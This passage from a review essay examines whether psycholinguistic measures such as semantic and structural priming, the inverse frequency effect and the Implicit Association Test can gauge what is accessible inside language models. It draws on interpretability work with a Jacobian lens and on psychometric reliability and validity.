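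Some results suggest that the priming is "automatic", since lag made no difference in base models and part of the effect remained despite the removal of answers and the swap of labels. But removing the answers shrank the effect by 85 percent, so it depends heavily on context. The absence of a lag effect is also weaker evidence in a transformer than in a person, because an attention head can reach a noun from 15 trials ago as directly as one from the previous trial.

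The benefit from repeating a noun could fade with lag even though the result is flat. With a lag of 1, a model has seen six classified nouns before the fourth exposure, and with a lag of 15 it has seen 48. If more examples improve performance on the task in general, that improvement could offset the fading.

The evidence for "controlled" is that the effect in instruct models fades with lag and reverses without the expected answers. As Ren and Wang mention, these models may instead have learned in training to avoid repeating themselves. The three dots could also cause a problem. A model given dots after every noun may predict dots again, and the margin then compares two answers to which the model assigns low probability.

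None of the experiments told a model to ignore the repetition, which would be a stronger test of automatic processing. Speed and effort cannot show whether the processing is automatic, since both kinds of model do the same computation for each token. The labels therefore describe two patterns of results, and the processes behind them are still uncertain. The difference between the patterns is real, though, as it appeared in both tasks and, in Llama 3, held up under three wordings of the prompt.

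### When only the structure repeats

English speakers can say either "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" or "A pilot bought an attorney a pie" to describe the same transfer. Linguists call the version with "for" or "to" the prepositional dative and the other the double-object dative. People who have just read or heard one version are more likely to use it in their next sentence, even if that sentence is about something else. This effect, called structural priming, helps separate the three accounts because the two sentences need not share any words.

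In *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) built a set of about 1.3 million sentence pairs to test for structural priming. Their measure works like facilitation between words, but with whole sentences. It is the log probability of a target after a prime with the same structure, minus its log probability after a prime with the alternative structure. The two primes have the same content, so a difference in topic cannot produce an effect. In the strictest set of datives, prime and target do not share "the" or "to". After the prime about the pilot and the pie, the target might be "The professor sent the tea to the band".

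GPT-2 Large, a base model from 2019, gave the target a higher probability after the matching prime for 65 percent of prepositional datives and 72 percent of double-object ones, which copying words cannot explain. The effect was smaller when other sentences came between prime and target, and for datives it fell drastically. That fits activation, and it is a reason not to assume that distance has no effect in base models generally. A base model can apparently look up a repeated noun across many trials but lose the influence of a sentence structure within a few sentences.

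The effect also grew with each additional prime, up to five. This looks like learning, but Sinclair and colleagues always compared the series with a single prime of the other structure. Five short, similar sentences may make another sentence like them more likely, whatever its structure, so five primes of the other structure would have been a fairer comparison.

Priming in the models also depends on the prime's words and meaning. Nonsense primes such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate" work on people about as well as sensible ones. In GPT-2 Large, nonsense primes had a weaker effect for double-object datives and passives, and none for prepositional datives and active sentences. Words shared between prime and target strengthened the effect, and function words such as "the" and "to" did so at least as much as nouns and verbs.

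Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, found the same sensitivity to function words in eight models, which also included Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. Repeating a preposition has no such effect in people. Structural priming in ordinary text, where function words constantly recur, therefore probably includes a good deal of copying.

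They also found that models usually favoured one structure. When prime and target shared no words, at most 38 percent of items showed priming in both directions. This is partly because the two targets can begin with the same words. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball", for example, share their first four words. If a double-object prime makes those words more likely, it raises the score for one target and lowers the score for the other by the same amount. Jumelet and colleagues therefore counted only the words from the point where the targets differ, which weakened this trade-off but did not remove it.

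### Why an unusual prime has more effect

Unexpected structures prime people more strongly. English speakers tend to say "gave her a book", so "gave a book to her" has more influence on their next sentence. Psycholinguists call this the inverse frequency effect, and it is their main argument that priming is learning rather than residual activation, the theory that a structure stays active for a while after use.

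Under residual activation, the boost depends on which structure the person has just processed, and how much they expected it should not matter. Under error-driven learning, the boost depends on how wrong the expectation was. In the simplest version, if $p$ is the probability that someone gave to the structure before it appeared and $\eta$ is a learning rate, then

$$\Delta p = \eta(1-p)$$

Suppose a person expects a double object after "gave" with a probability of 0.8, and the learning rate is 0.1. A double-object sentence raises the expectation of that structure by 0.02. A prepositional sentence, which had a probability of 0.2, raises the expectation of the prepositional structure by 0.08, four times as much.

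Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, looked for this effect in language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to adapt to examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. They first measured how strongly each model preferred the prepositional structure for each of 22 verbs. Then they primed the model with one sentence and measured its preference in a target with a different verb:

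$$\text{preference} = \frac{P(\text{prepositional} \mid \text{prime})}{P(\text{prepositional} \mid \text{prime}) + P(\text{double object} \mid \text{prime})}$$

Error-driven learning predicts that the model's preference for the prepositional structure after a prime falls as the prime's verb becomes more strongly associated with that structure. A prepositional prime with such a verb is unsurprising, so it adds little to the preference, while a double-object prime with the same verb is surprising and shifts the model further toward the double-object structure.

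As a check, they trained the smallest GPT-2 on single prime sentences, which is error-driven learning by construction, and found the expected slopes. With the prime only in the prompt, GPT-2 did not show this effect at any of three sizes, Llama 2 showed it unevenly, and GPT-3 showed it more clearly. In GPT-3, when the recipient was a pronoun, the preference fell by 0.078 from one extreme of verb preference to the other, less than half the ordinary priming effect of about 0.18. Without pronouns, the slopes were also negative, but too uncertain to rule out zero.

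Jumelet and colleagues found supporting evidence with another method. Across their eight models, primes had a stronger effect when the model assigned them a low probability, and also when their verb usually takes the other structure. Together with similarity and shared words, these factors explained about a quarter of the variation in priming.

The inverse frequency effect is good evidence against residual activation as the only mechanism, but it does not establish that a model calculates an error while processing text. People tend to repeat unusual structures when they write, so a model could have learned the pattern from its training text, like any other regularity. Jumelet and colleagues suggest training models on text with known statistics to rule out such indirect causes.

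Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) later tested activation more directly in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*. They gave Llama models several sentences with the same verb and structure, and recorded the internal vector at the verb of the last one. They then averaged ten such vectors and added the result to the model's vector at the verb of a new sentence, with no prime in the prompt. This is close to what residual activation describes, since only a state is carried over.

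In the 40-layer version of Llama 2, vectors from layer 15 onward produced ordinary structural priming for all 22 verbs, but not the inverse frequency effect. The slope ran the other way, so a verb that preferred the prepositional structure pushed the next sentence further towards it. The vectors did contain something like an error signal, because Zhou and colleagues could edit it and shift the model's preference by a matching amount, but the model did not use this signal when they added the unedited vector.

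Activation therefore seems to be enough for the basic effect, but the extra influence of unusual primes requires something more. This conclusion applies only to vectors taken at the verb, where the model has not yet read the words that reveal the current sentence's structure. A vector from later in the sentence might carry what is missing.

### Priming in the text that models write

These experiments measured the probability of sentences that the researchers had written. Pucci and colleagues instead had seven base models complete sentences such as "The student sent the". After a dative prime, the models produced the matching structure more often than after no prime, an unrelated kind of sentence, or the other dative.

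Whether the rarer structure showed more priming depended on whether the increase was measured in percentage points or as a proportion. Prepositional datives, which the models wrote more often anyway, rose by more percentage points, but double-object datives rose by a larger proportion. For example, if the common structure goes from 10 to 20 percent of completions and the rarer one from 2 to 5 percent, the common one gains 10 points and the rarer one only 3, but the common one doubles while the rarer one becomes two and a half times as frequent. Only the proportional result fits the inverse frequency effect.

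A separate program labelled the completions, sometimes wrongly. In a hand-checked sample from one model, only half of its prepositional dative labels were correct. These errors matter less for comparing primes than for comparing the two structures, because the program missed more of one structure than of the other.

Completions that matched the structure of the prime also repeated more of its words. This could mean that word priming and structural priming reinforce each other. Some of this repetition may be unavoidable, because every prepositional dative needs a preposition such as "to" or "for".

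Most of this work on structure used base models, or too few instruct models to compare the two kinds. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compares eight base models from the Llama and Gemma families with their instruct versions. Each model generated replacements for one speaker's turns at 1,901 points in recorded human conversations. All eight instruct models reused more grammatical rules from the previous turn than their base versions did, and more than the human speakers had.

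The instruct models also overlapped more with random turns that they had not just read, presumably because their grammar had become more uniform. Their higher overlap with the previous turn is therefore not enough to show stronger priming. Priming should make a model overlap more with the real previous turn than with random turns, and this difference was smaller in instruct models than in base models. This agrees with the weaker repetition effect that Ren and Wang found.

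### Priming that outlasts the prompt

A prime that appears only in the prompt does not change the model's parameters, much as a prime in the compound-cue theory does not change memory. Training on a text changes the parameters, so its effects remain when the text is no longer in the input.

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model learns one odd text. It uses 1,320 short texts built around 12 keywords, including "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "haggis". In one text, hurricanes are popular gathering places and people associate joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, a model generated the claim that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion".

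The priming score is the average factor by which the keyword's probability rises in sentences on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is":

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{mean}_j \, \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid T_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid T_j)}$$

The $T_j$ are the test sentences. A sentence in which training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.0001 to 0.01 contributes a factor of 100. The effect was much weaker in sentences on other themes, such as countries or jobs.

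Sun and colleagues measured eight properties of each text before training. The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword at its place in the text. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand later spread into unrelated answers, while more probable keywords spread little. Each keyword appeared in 110 different texts, and the relationship held among the texts that shared a keyword, so it does not merely reflect a difference between rare and common words. It appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and after as few as three presentations of a text.

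Error-driven learning predicts the direction of the effect, but the threshold is harder to explain. In standard training, each step raises the score of the correct word in proportion to the error, $1-p$, where $p$ is the word's current probability. The error is 0.9 for a word with a probability of 0.1 and 0.999 for a word with a probability of 0.001, which is a small difference compared with the difference in how much the two words later spread.

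The total change in the keyword's probability may matter more than the size of one step. For a model to become almost certain of the keyword, the probability has to rise about 10-fold if it starts at 0.1, and about 100,000-fold if it starts at 0.00001. If the total change explains priming, priming should increase as the model memorises the text. Sun and colleagues found that priming and memorisation rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and they say they still don't understand the mechanism.

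They did show that the keyword's probability affects priming. They took the 48 texts with the strongest priming and added versions that made the surprising word more predictable by leading up to it in smaller steps. The typical priming score fell by 75 percent in PaLM 2 and by 50 percent in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text. In PaLM 2, ordinary rewording of the same texts reduced priming less, which suggests that the drop was not only due to the tendency of extreme scores to fall when measured again.

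Memorising a text and spreading its keyword can also be partly separated. When Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8 percent of the changes to PaLM 2's parameters, the typical priming score dropped by 96 percent, but memory for the text stayed largely intact.

Finally, they put the same texts in the prompt without training the model on them. The link between a keyword's probability and its later spread was much weaker, though still visible for some keywords, such as "electrician". This fits the small and uneven inverse frequency effects that Zhou and colleagues found in prompts. A surprising word or structure can have extra influence in both settings, but the evidence for learning from errors is much stronger when training changes the model's parameters.

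## Do these measures agree with what can be read inside the model?

Latency and priming agree with what can be read inside the model in some tasks but not in others. When a model is about to name a sport or a country, the candidates that stand out in its internal vectors are mostly the ones it is most likely to say. But some information affects the next word but not the model's answers to questions, and other information can be active inside the model without affecting the next word.

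Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked inside Claude models for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. This readiness is close to accessibility, so their method may provide a way to check surprisal, settling depth and priming.

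### What the Jacobian lens computes

Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens first estimates what the later layers usually do with an intermediate vector. Gurnee and colleagues computed it in three steps:

1. They ran a text through the model and took the vector at one layer, $\ell$, and one position in the text, $t$.
2. They calculated how a tiny change in that vector would change the final layer's vectors at the same position and at later ones.
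3. They did the same for other positions and for a thousand texts, and averaged the results.

This gives one matrix for each layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t'$ is the position where the effect appears. To read a vector, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual final steps:

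$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from an effect that occurs in only one context. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in a text about insects, 0.1 in a recipe and 0.2 in a news report. The average is 0.2, so the lens links that direction to "spider". A direction that raised the score by 0.6 in one text out of a thousand, and did nothing in the others, would average only 0.0006.

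Because the Jacobian lens also counts effects on later positions, it can pick up concepts that the model is not about to output. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the Hugging Face website, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The text was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "Spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, although the word does not appear in the text and would make no sense as the next word. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

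The same property makes the Jacobian lens a poor predictor of the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that at most layers it matched the actual next-word probabilities less well than the logit lens or the tuned lens did. They don't consider this a fault, because they want to know what the model could say. But it means the layer where a concept first appears in the Jacobian lens does not measure the time to decision.

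### How much the J-space holds

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so adding enough of these directions together could reproduce any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that combine positive amounts of only a few token directions, usually 25 at most. The J-space part of a vector is the nearest such combination, and the rest lies outside the J-space.

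*J-Space* chose 25 directions by adding them one at a time until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would, which typically happened at about 25 in the middle layers. Together, these directions never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's vectors beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* notes that this does not mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions or holds a tenth of its information.

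Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the workspace's capacity at a few dozen concepts. That is probably too high if a concept means a separate idea, because several tokens can express the same idea. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 unrelated words, and counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 in the lens at any relevant layer. Only about six of the words read so far were present at a time, and one or two at any single layer.

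The relevant layers run from about 38 to 92, where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last. Below this range the readings are mostly noise, and above it they become predictions of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it.

One experiment suggests that the model's representations do change near layer 38. Researchers blended the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and measured the result without the lens. In early layers, the model's vectors reflected the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, they were close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them.

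The best reason to use the J-space as a criterion for what a model can report comes from another experiment. Researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's vector for each concept into its J-space part, which typically held 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the rest. They then replaced the chosen item with another by changing only one part at a time, scaling both changes to the same size. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials when they changed the J-space part, and in 5 percent when they changed the rest. The 5 percent fell to zero when they also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

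### Changing Spanish to French

In the replacement technique, Gurnee and colleagues measure how strongly a vector points in each of two words' directions, then swap the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. If the amounts are 0.9 for "Spanish" and 0.1 for "French", they become 0.1 and 0.9.

In their main test of this kind, the model (Claude Sonnet 4.5, as in most of the experiments) read a passage in Spanish that never named the language. The researchers made the exchange at the tokens of the question or instruction that came with the passage:

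| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |

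The experiment was repeated with eight passages. The answers to the first four kinds of question followed the exchange on essentially every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. Every task requires the model to use the fact that the passage is in Spanish, but the model seems to use the J-space for only some of them.

The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task was, so finding a concept in the J-space does not show that the model is using it for the task.

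The unaffected tasks are harder to interpret than the affected ones, because an exchange can fail either when the model does not use the concept or when the lens has the wrong direction for it. In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers in questions about them. The answer changed as expected in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none of 48 with numbers. The model must use the number in the question, so perhaps it represents small numbers in a form that the lens misses. Writing in Spanish could likewise depend on a representation of the language that the lens does not capture.

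Another case avoids part of this problem, because the information was missing from the lens as well. The model read passages with lines of roughly equal length. When it continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and it answered "46". Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When the model was asked for only the number's first letter, the swap changed "F" to "S". The swap did not affect where the model broke its lines.

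Line length therefore influenced the model's output in all three tasks, but it entered the J-space only when a question required it. Asking about a state can change that state, as the experiments on self-ratings also showed. If asked directly about line length, the model would answer correctly, but its answer would not be evidence that line length had been in the J-space before the question.

### Naming France and avoiding it

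To separate a prime's automatic influence from its deliberate use, psychologists ask people either to give the primed response or to avoid it. A prime can lead someone to give a response without realising where it came from, but avoiding that response on purpose requires some awareness of it. If people keep giving the primed response when told not to, the prime is probably influencing them automatically.

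Gurnee and colleagues adapted this test. For example, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France without naming it. The model then had to name either the country the sentence describes or a different one. They kept the 63 items on which the model gave the implied answer a probability of at least 0.85 when asked to name it and at most 0.15 when asked to avoid it.

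Next, they removed the implied concept's direction from the model's vectors, either early in the range (layers 38 to 54) or late (layers 75 to 92). Removing it late made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as expected if these layers prepare the output. Removing it early left naming almost unchanged, but the model failed to avoid the concept about five times as often.

They had selected items with few failures, so almost any disturbance could have increased the number. To check for this, they removed a different concept of the same kind, such as another country, with equal force. Failures increased only slightly, so most of the effect was specific to the implied concept.

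This complicates the use of the J-space as a criterion. Naming a country is an explicit report, yet the model could do it without the country's direction in the early layers, perhaps because later layers could recover the concept from elsewhere. If researchers had only asked the model to name the country, they would have found nothing wrong. The early J-space seems to matter for deliberately controlling a response, and the late J-space for producing it.

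### What outside experts doubt

Anthropic invited three commentaries and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The commentators mostly discuss whether the model has something like consciousness, but several of their points are also relevant to accessibility.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, which is the theory behind the project. It holds that the brain has many specialised systems that work separately, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small workspace they all share. Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space a landmark finding but list several differences from the brain. For example, people can hold only three or four items in mind, compared with 25 in the J-space, although Dehaene and Naccache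 suspect that redundant tokens inflate that figure. They also wanted better evidence that concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-none way, as the theory requires. The experiment with blended countries, which came after their first draft, provides some of that evidence.

Their most important point for measures of latency is that the brain keeps information active through loops between regions, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass. Layer depth may partly substitute for time, but a model does not have to keep a concept active to use it later, because it can attend to earlier tokens.

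Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, most of them at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, accept that some of the model's internal representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. For example, representations useful for arithmetic and for creative writing might become available through separate mechanisms and have little influence on each other. If so, accessibility would not be a single quantity that latency could measure.

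They also describe the J-space as an approximation, because it depends on the model's vocabulary. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have a separate direction even though they mean the same thing, while "sheepdog" may have none because it takes more than one token. A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot access the concept.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind, repeated part of the work with two colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Exchanging concepts had a weak positive effect on what the model reported. Telling the model to hold a concept in mind had a moderate effect on the lens's output, and tests involving translation and spelling errors also worked. Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was weaker.

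The results for two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?", were ambiguous. Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suggests that the questions were too easy, and that the directions for "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that changing one also changes the other. In Claude, by contrast, swapping the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model works out the country first.

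Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models have an internal space for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful access to it. The group does not list the Spanish–French exchange or the avoidance test among the experiments it repeated. Both results come from one company's models, with eight passages and 63 items, and depend on changing the model's vectors. Nanda expects errors in the lens to matter more for such interventions than for reading the vectors without changing them.

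### What follows for priming

Suppose "airplane" raises the log probability of "pilot" by 2 bits. The prime may have brought the concept of a pilot into the J-space, where the model could report it and reason with it. Or it may have worked through the kind of automatic processing that continues a Spanish text in Spanish. Either could produce the same change in probability, so the change alone cannot show that the model can report the concept or reason with it.

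Structural priming is probably of the automatic kind. Gurnee and colleagues found that the features outside the J-space mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, such as the loop variable in code. A sentence's structure could therefore prime the next sentence without any information about that structure entering the J-space.

A concept can also be readable inside the model without appearing in its output. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word in the lens across a range of layers, but the model simply copied the sentence. Measuring only the surprisal of the copied words would have missed this.

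The two kinds of measure agree when the task is to name something. For 14 categories, such as sports and countries, Gurnee and colleagues compared how ten candidates ranked in the lens with how they ranked in the model's output. The rankings were usually highly correlated, and more so in later layers. Some of this agreement is built in, because the lens is derived from effects on the model's output.

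Some of their results look like priming inside the J-space. After the model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". In lists from a single category, nearly all 80 words, including those the model had not yet read, were present within the first few items. The words stayed, however long ago the model had read them, until the list changed to another category, and then disappeared within a few items. This looks more like one topic displacing another than like activation fading with time. However, a list of animals also makes more animals likely to follow, so the lens may partly show the model preparing to continue the list.

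Mentioning a concept in the prompt also brought it to the top of the lens on most trials, almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, but calling it irrelevant reduced its presence.

Dehaene and Naccache describe a preliminary result suggesting that the model's need for the J-space to link two words depends on the distance between them. The model saw sequences in which the first word determined the last. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Removing the J-space impaired the model's ability to complete a sequence when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. If priming works the same way, a prime directly before its target could affect it without the J-space, while a more distant prime would depend on the J-space.

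### The comparison that is missing

Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor the commentators report a test of whether priming effects, settling depth or reasoning length follow the contents of the J-space. Such a test could start with word pairs like those in the Semantic Priming Project, limited to single-token targets. For each target, researchers would measure facilitation in bits and use a lens other than the Jacobian lens to find the layer at which the target settles. They would also record how much the related prime raises the target in the Jacobian lens just before the target appears. This reading should come from the earlier part of the J-space range, because the late part mostly reflects the next word and would agree with output probability almost automatically.

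A correlation would not show that facilitation depends on the J-space, since the same prime could affect the J-space and the output separately. A test of this would remove the target's direction in the early part of the range and measure facilitation again. Suppose that "pilot" has a probability of 0.04 after "airplane" and 0.01 after "table", and that these become 0.012 and 0.008 after the removal. Facilitation falls from 2 bits to log₂(0.012/0.008), or about 0.6 bits, so about 1.4 bits depended on the J-space. Comparing the two primes matters because the removal makes "pilot" less likely after either of them. Removing an unrelated word's direction would show how much of the drop comes from disturbing the model in general.

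A large drop in facilitation would be more informative than no drop. Nanda expects removing a direction to take out only part of a concept, so any remaining facilitation could come from automatic processing or from the part of the concept that the lens missed.

A model that reasons at length might even hold less in its J-space at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-space directions while the model solved mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps held the intermediate results. Researchers would need to compare long and short reasoning on the same problems to test this.

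## What would show that such a measure is valid?

The best evidence would come from strengthening or weakening a concept inside a model by known amounts and checking whether the measure changes accordingly. Psychologists cannot do this with people, so they judge their tests by less direct evidence. For priming and the Implicit Association Test (IAT), that evidence is strong for average effects but weak for individual scores.

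### Reliability and construct validity

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. Psychologists check this by having people take the same test twice and correlating the two sets of scores (retest reliability), or by correlating scores on one half of a test with scores on the other (split-half reliability). Internal consistency, a related figure, is higher when scores on the items within one sitting correlate more strongly with each other.

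Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. Counting the letters in a word gives the same result every time, but the count is not a valid measure of how readily the word comes to mind.

Convergent evidence shows that a test agrees with other tests of the same property. Discriminant evidence shows that the test does not also measure properties it isn't meant to, and predictive evidence shows that its scores predict behaviour that the property should influence. Ratliff and Smith add comparisons between groups whose scores should differ. On the Project Implicit website, for example, 73 percent of White participants and 41 percent of Black participants had IAT scores favouring White people.

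### The human record

*Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the test's retest reliability averages 0.50 over 58 studies and its internal consistency 0.80 over 257 studies. They interpret the retest figure to mean that about half of the variation in single scores reflects something stable about people. Because internal consistency is 0.30 higher, another 30 percent or so of the variation probably reflects the occasion of testing, and the remaining 20 percent is probably noise. A researcher looking for lasting attitudes would count the 30 percent as error, but it may be what someone studying momentary accessibility wants to measure.

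Greenwald and colleagues warn that one score is too unreliable to diagnose one person. Averaging helps. If a single test has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ tests has

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.5$ and eight tests, this gives 0.89. Researchers found the same value for people who took the test eight times over two years.

Researchers disagree more about how well the scores predict behaviour. Greenwald and other colleagues gave the most favourable estimate in *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009). Across 122 research reports, IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgements and physiological responses. Answers to direct questions predicted these outcomes better overall (0.361), but were less accurate on socially sensitive topics.

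*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) was much less favourable. Replication Index's *The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT* (2019) quotes its conclusion that the test gives little insight into who will discriminate against whom, and no more than direct questions do. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) combined 217 reports on 36,071 people. Indirect and direct measures each predicted some variation in behaviour that the other did not, with standardised coefficients of 0.14 and 0.11 respectively, but the results varied greatly from study to study.

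*A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* later compared how well four indirect tests predicted 250 outcomes. The average correlation with those outcomes was 0.079 for the IAT and 0.028 for evaluative priming, in which people classify adjectives after seeing pictures.

*Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* also provides some discriminant evidence. It compared an IAT on race with one on hair, and each predicted outcomes beyond the other and beyond questionnaires, with a coefficient of about 0.10. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argues that the test adds too little to questionnaires to matter in practice. The two claims are compatible, because a coefficient of 0.10 can reflect a real effect that is of little practical use.

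Forscher, Lai and their co-authors (2019) did a meta-analysis of attempts to change people's associations, which is the closest that research on people comes to setting an association's strength. They found that such attempts can change scores on indirect measures, but that these changes did not explain any change in behaviour. Perhaps associations have little influence on behaviour, or perhaps the attempts changed how people did the test without changing the associations. Researchers cannot tell which from the scores, because nobody knows how strong the associations were before and after the attempts.

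Individual priming scores are even less stable than IAT scores. *Individual Differences in Semantic Priming Performance* (Yap, Hutchison and Tan, 2016) compared the priming effects of 498 people in two sessions up to a week apart. The correlation between sessions was 0.25 to 0.31 when the target was the prime's most common associate, and 0.07 to 0.11 for other associates. Buchanan and colleagues found priming in all 19 languages they analysed, but report a split-half reliability of 0.08 for participants.

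Stolz, Besner and Carr (2005) found no correlation under conditions that favour automatic priming, where the target follows the prime quickly and few pairs are related. Reliability rose when people had more reason to use the prime deliberately. The stable part of a person's priming score may therefore reflect strategy more than automatic association. Repetition priming seems to be different. Waechter, Stolz and Besner, in *Visual word recognition*, found that individual differences in its size were largely reliable.

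### How a strong effect can measure people badly

A 30 ms effect that turns up in every language hardly looks unreliable. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain the contradiction in *The reliability paradox*. Experimenters call an effect reliable if it nearly always replicates, which is easiest when everyone shows it to about the same degree. Researchers who compare people call a measure reliable if it ranks them consistently, which is impossible when they are all alike:

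$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{error variance} + \text{variance between sessions}}$$

Suppose that people's true priming effects average 30 ms with a standard deviation of 5 ms, and that each person's measured score includes noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms. If nothing changes between sessions, the reliability is 25/(25 + 400), or 0.06. Yet the average over 100 people has a standard error of only about 2 ms, so the effect is clear. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 20 ms, reliability would rise to 0.5, but the average would be less precise.

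Hedge and colleagues tested students twice, usually three weeks apart, on seven classic tasks chosen for their robust effects. Retest reliabilities ranged from 0 to 0.82 and were surprisingly low for most of the tasks, mainly because the students differed so little from one another.

Low reliability also hides real relationships. If two properties have a true correlation $r_{\text{true}}$, the correlation between imperfect measures of them is

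$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_x \times \text{rel}_y}$$

If an association and a behaviour have a true correlation of 0.5, and their measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.32. Replacing the IAT with a priming score of reliability 0.08 would lower it to about 0.13. Dividing an observed correlation by the same square root estimates the true one, so with the original reliabilities an observed 0.274 would imply a true correlation of about 0.43. This correction does not make the test better for judging one person, because anyone who uses it has only the noisy score.

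### What counts as an individual?

Reliability depends on what counts as an individual, which is obvious when a test ranks people but not when it ranks language models. An individual could be a model, a model with a particular prompt, or a single sampled answer. A model that always picks its most probable token will usually repeat its answer word for word. Its retest reliability is then nearly perfect, even if rewording the question would change the answer, so reliability across rewordings is more useful.

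Researchers who study accessibility often want to compare contents inside the same model rather than rank models. The contents then take the place of people in the formula for reliability, which can change the result widely. Buchanan and colleagues found a reliability of 0.08 for participants but 0.56 for word pairs, and they estimate that a reliability of 0.80 would take about 557 participants per condition. A model can give 557 answers in minutes, although repeated answers to one prompt are less informative than answers from 557 different people.

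The validity evidence for the human IAT also comes from a task that people do as fast as they can. A word-choice test doesn't put a model under time pressure, and its result depends on whether the model's reasoning is switched on, a setting with no human counterpart. Apsel and Jones nearly eliminated one of Claude Opus 4.1's stereotypes by switching reasoning on. Evidence that the score without reasoning is valid would therefore not show that the score with reasoning is valid.

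The evidence on whether different tests agree is not encouraging either. For gender and careers, Cohen and Kincaid found that Claude Sonnet-4 made more errors on pairings that contradicted the stereotype, whereas Lee and Lai found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned for longer on pairings that agreed with it. The studies used different versions of Claude, so their disagreement is not conclusive. Giving all the tests to one model would be fairer. Another check is to compare groups of models that should differ, but this is harder because nobody knows in advance which models should have the stronger associations.

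The standard tests are in the training data. A model may recognise the IAT, as Claude often did, and adjust its answers to suit the test. Changing the words would not prevent this, because the model could still recognise the format.

### When a test measures a habit of answering

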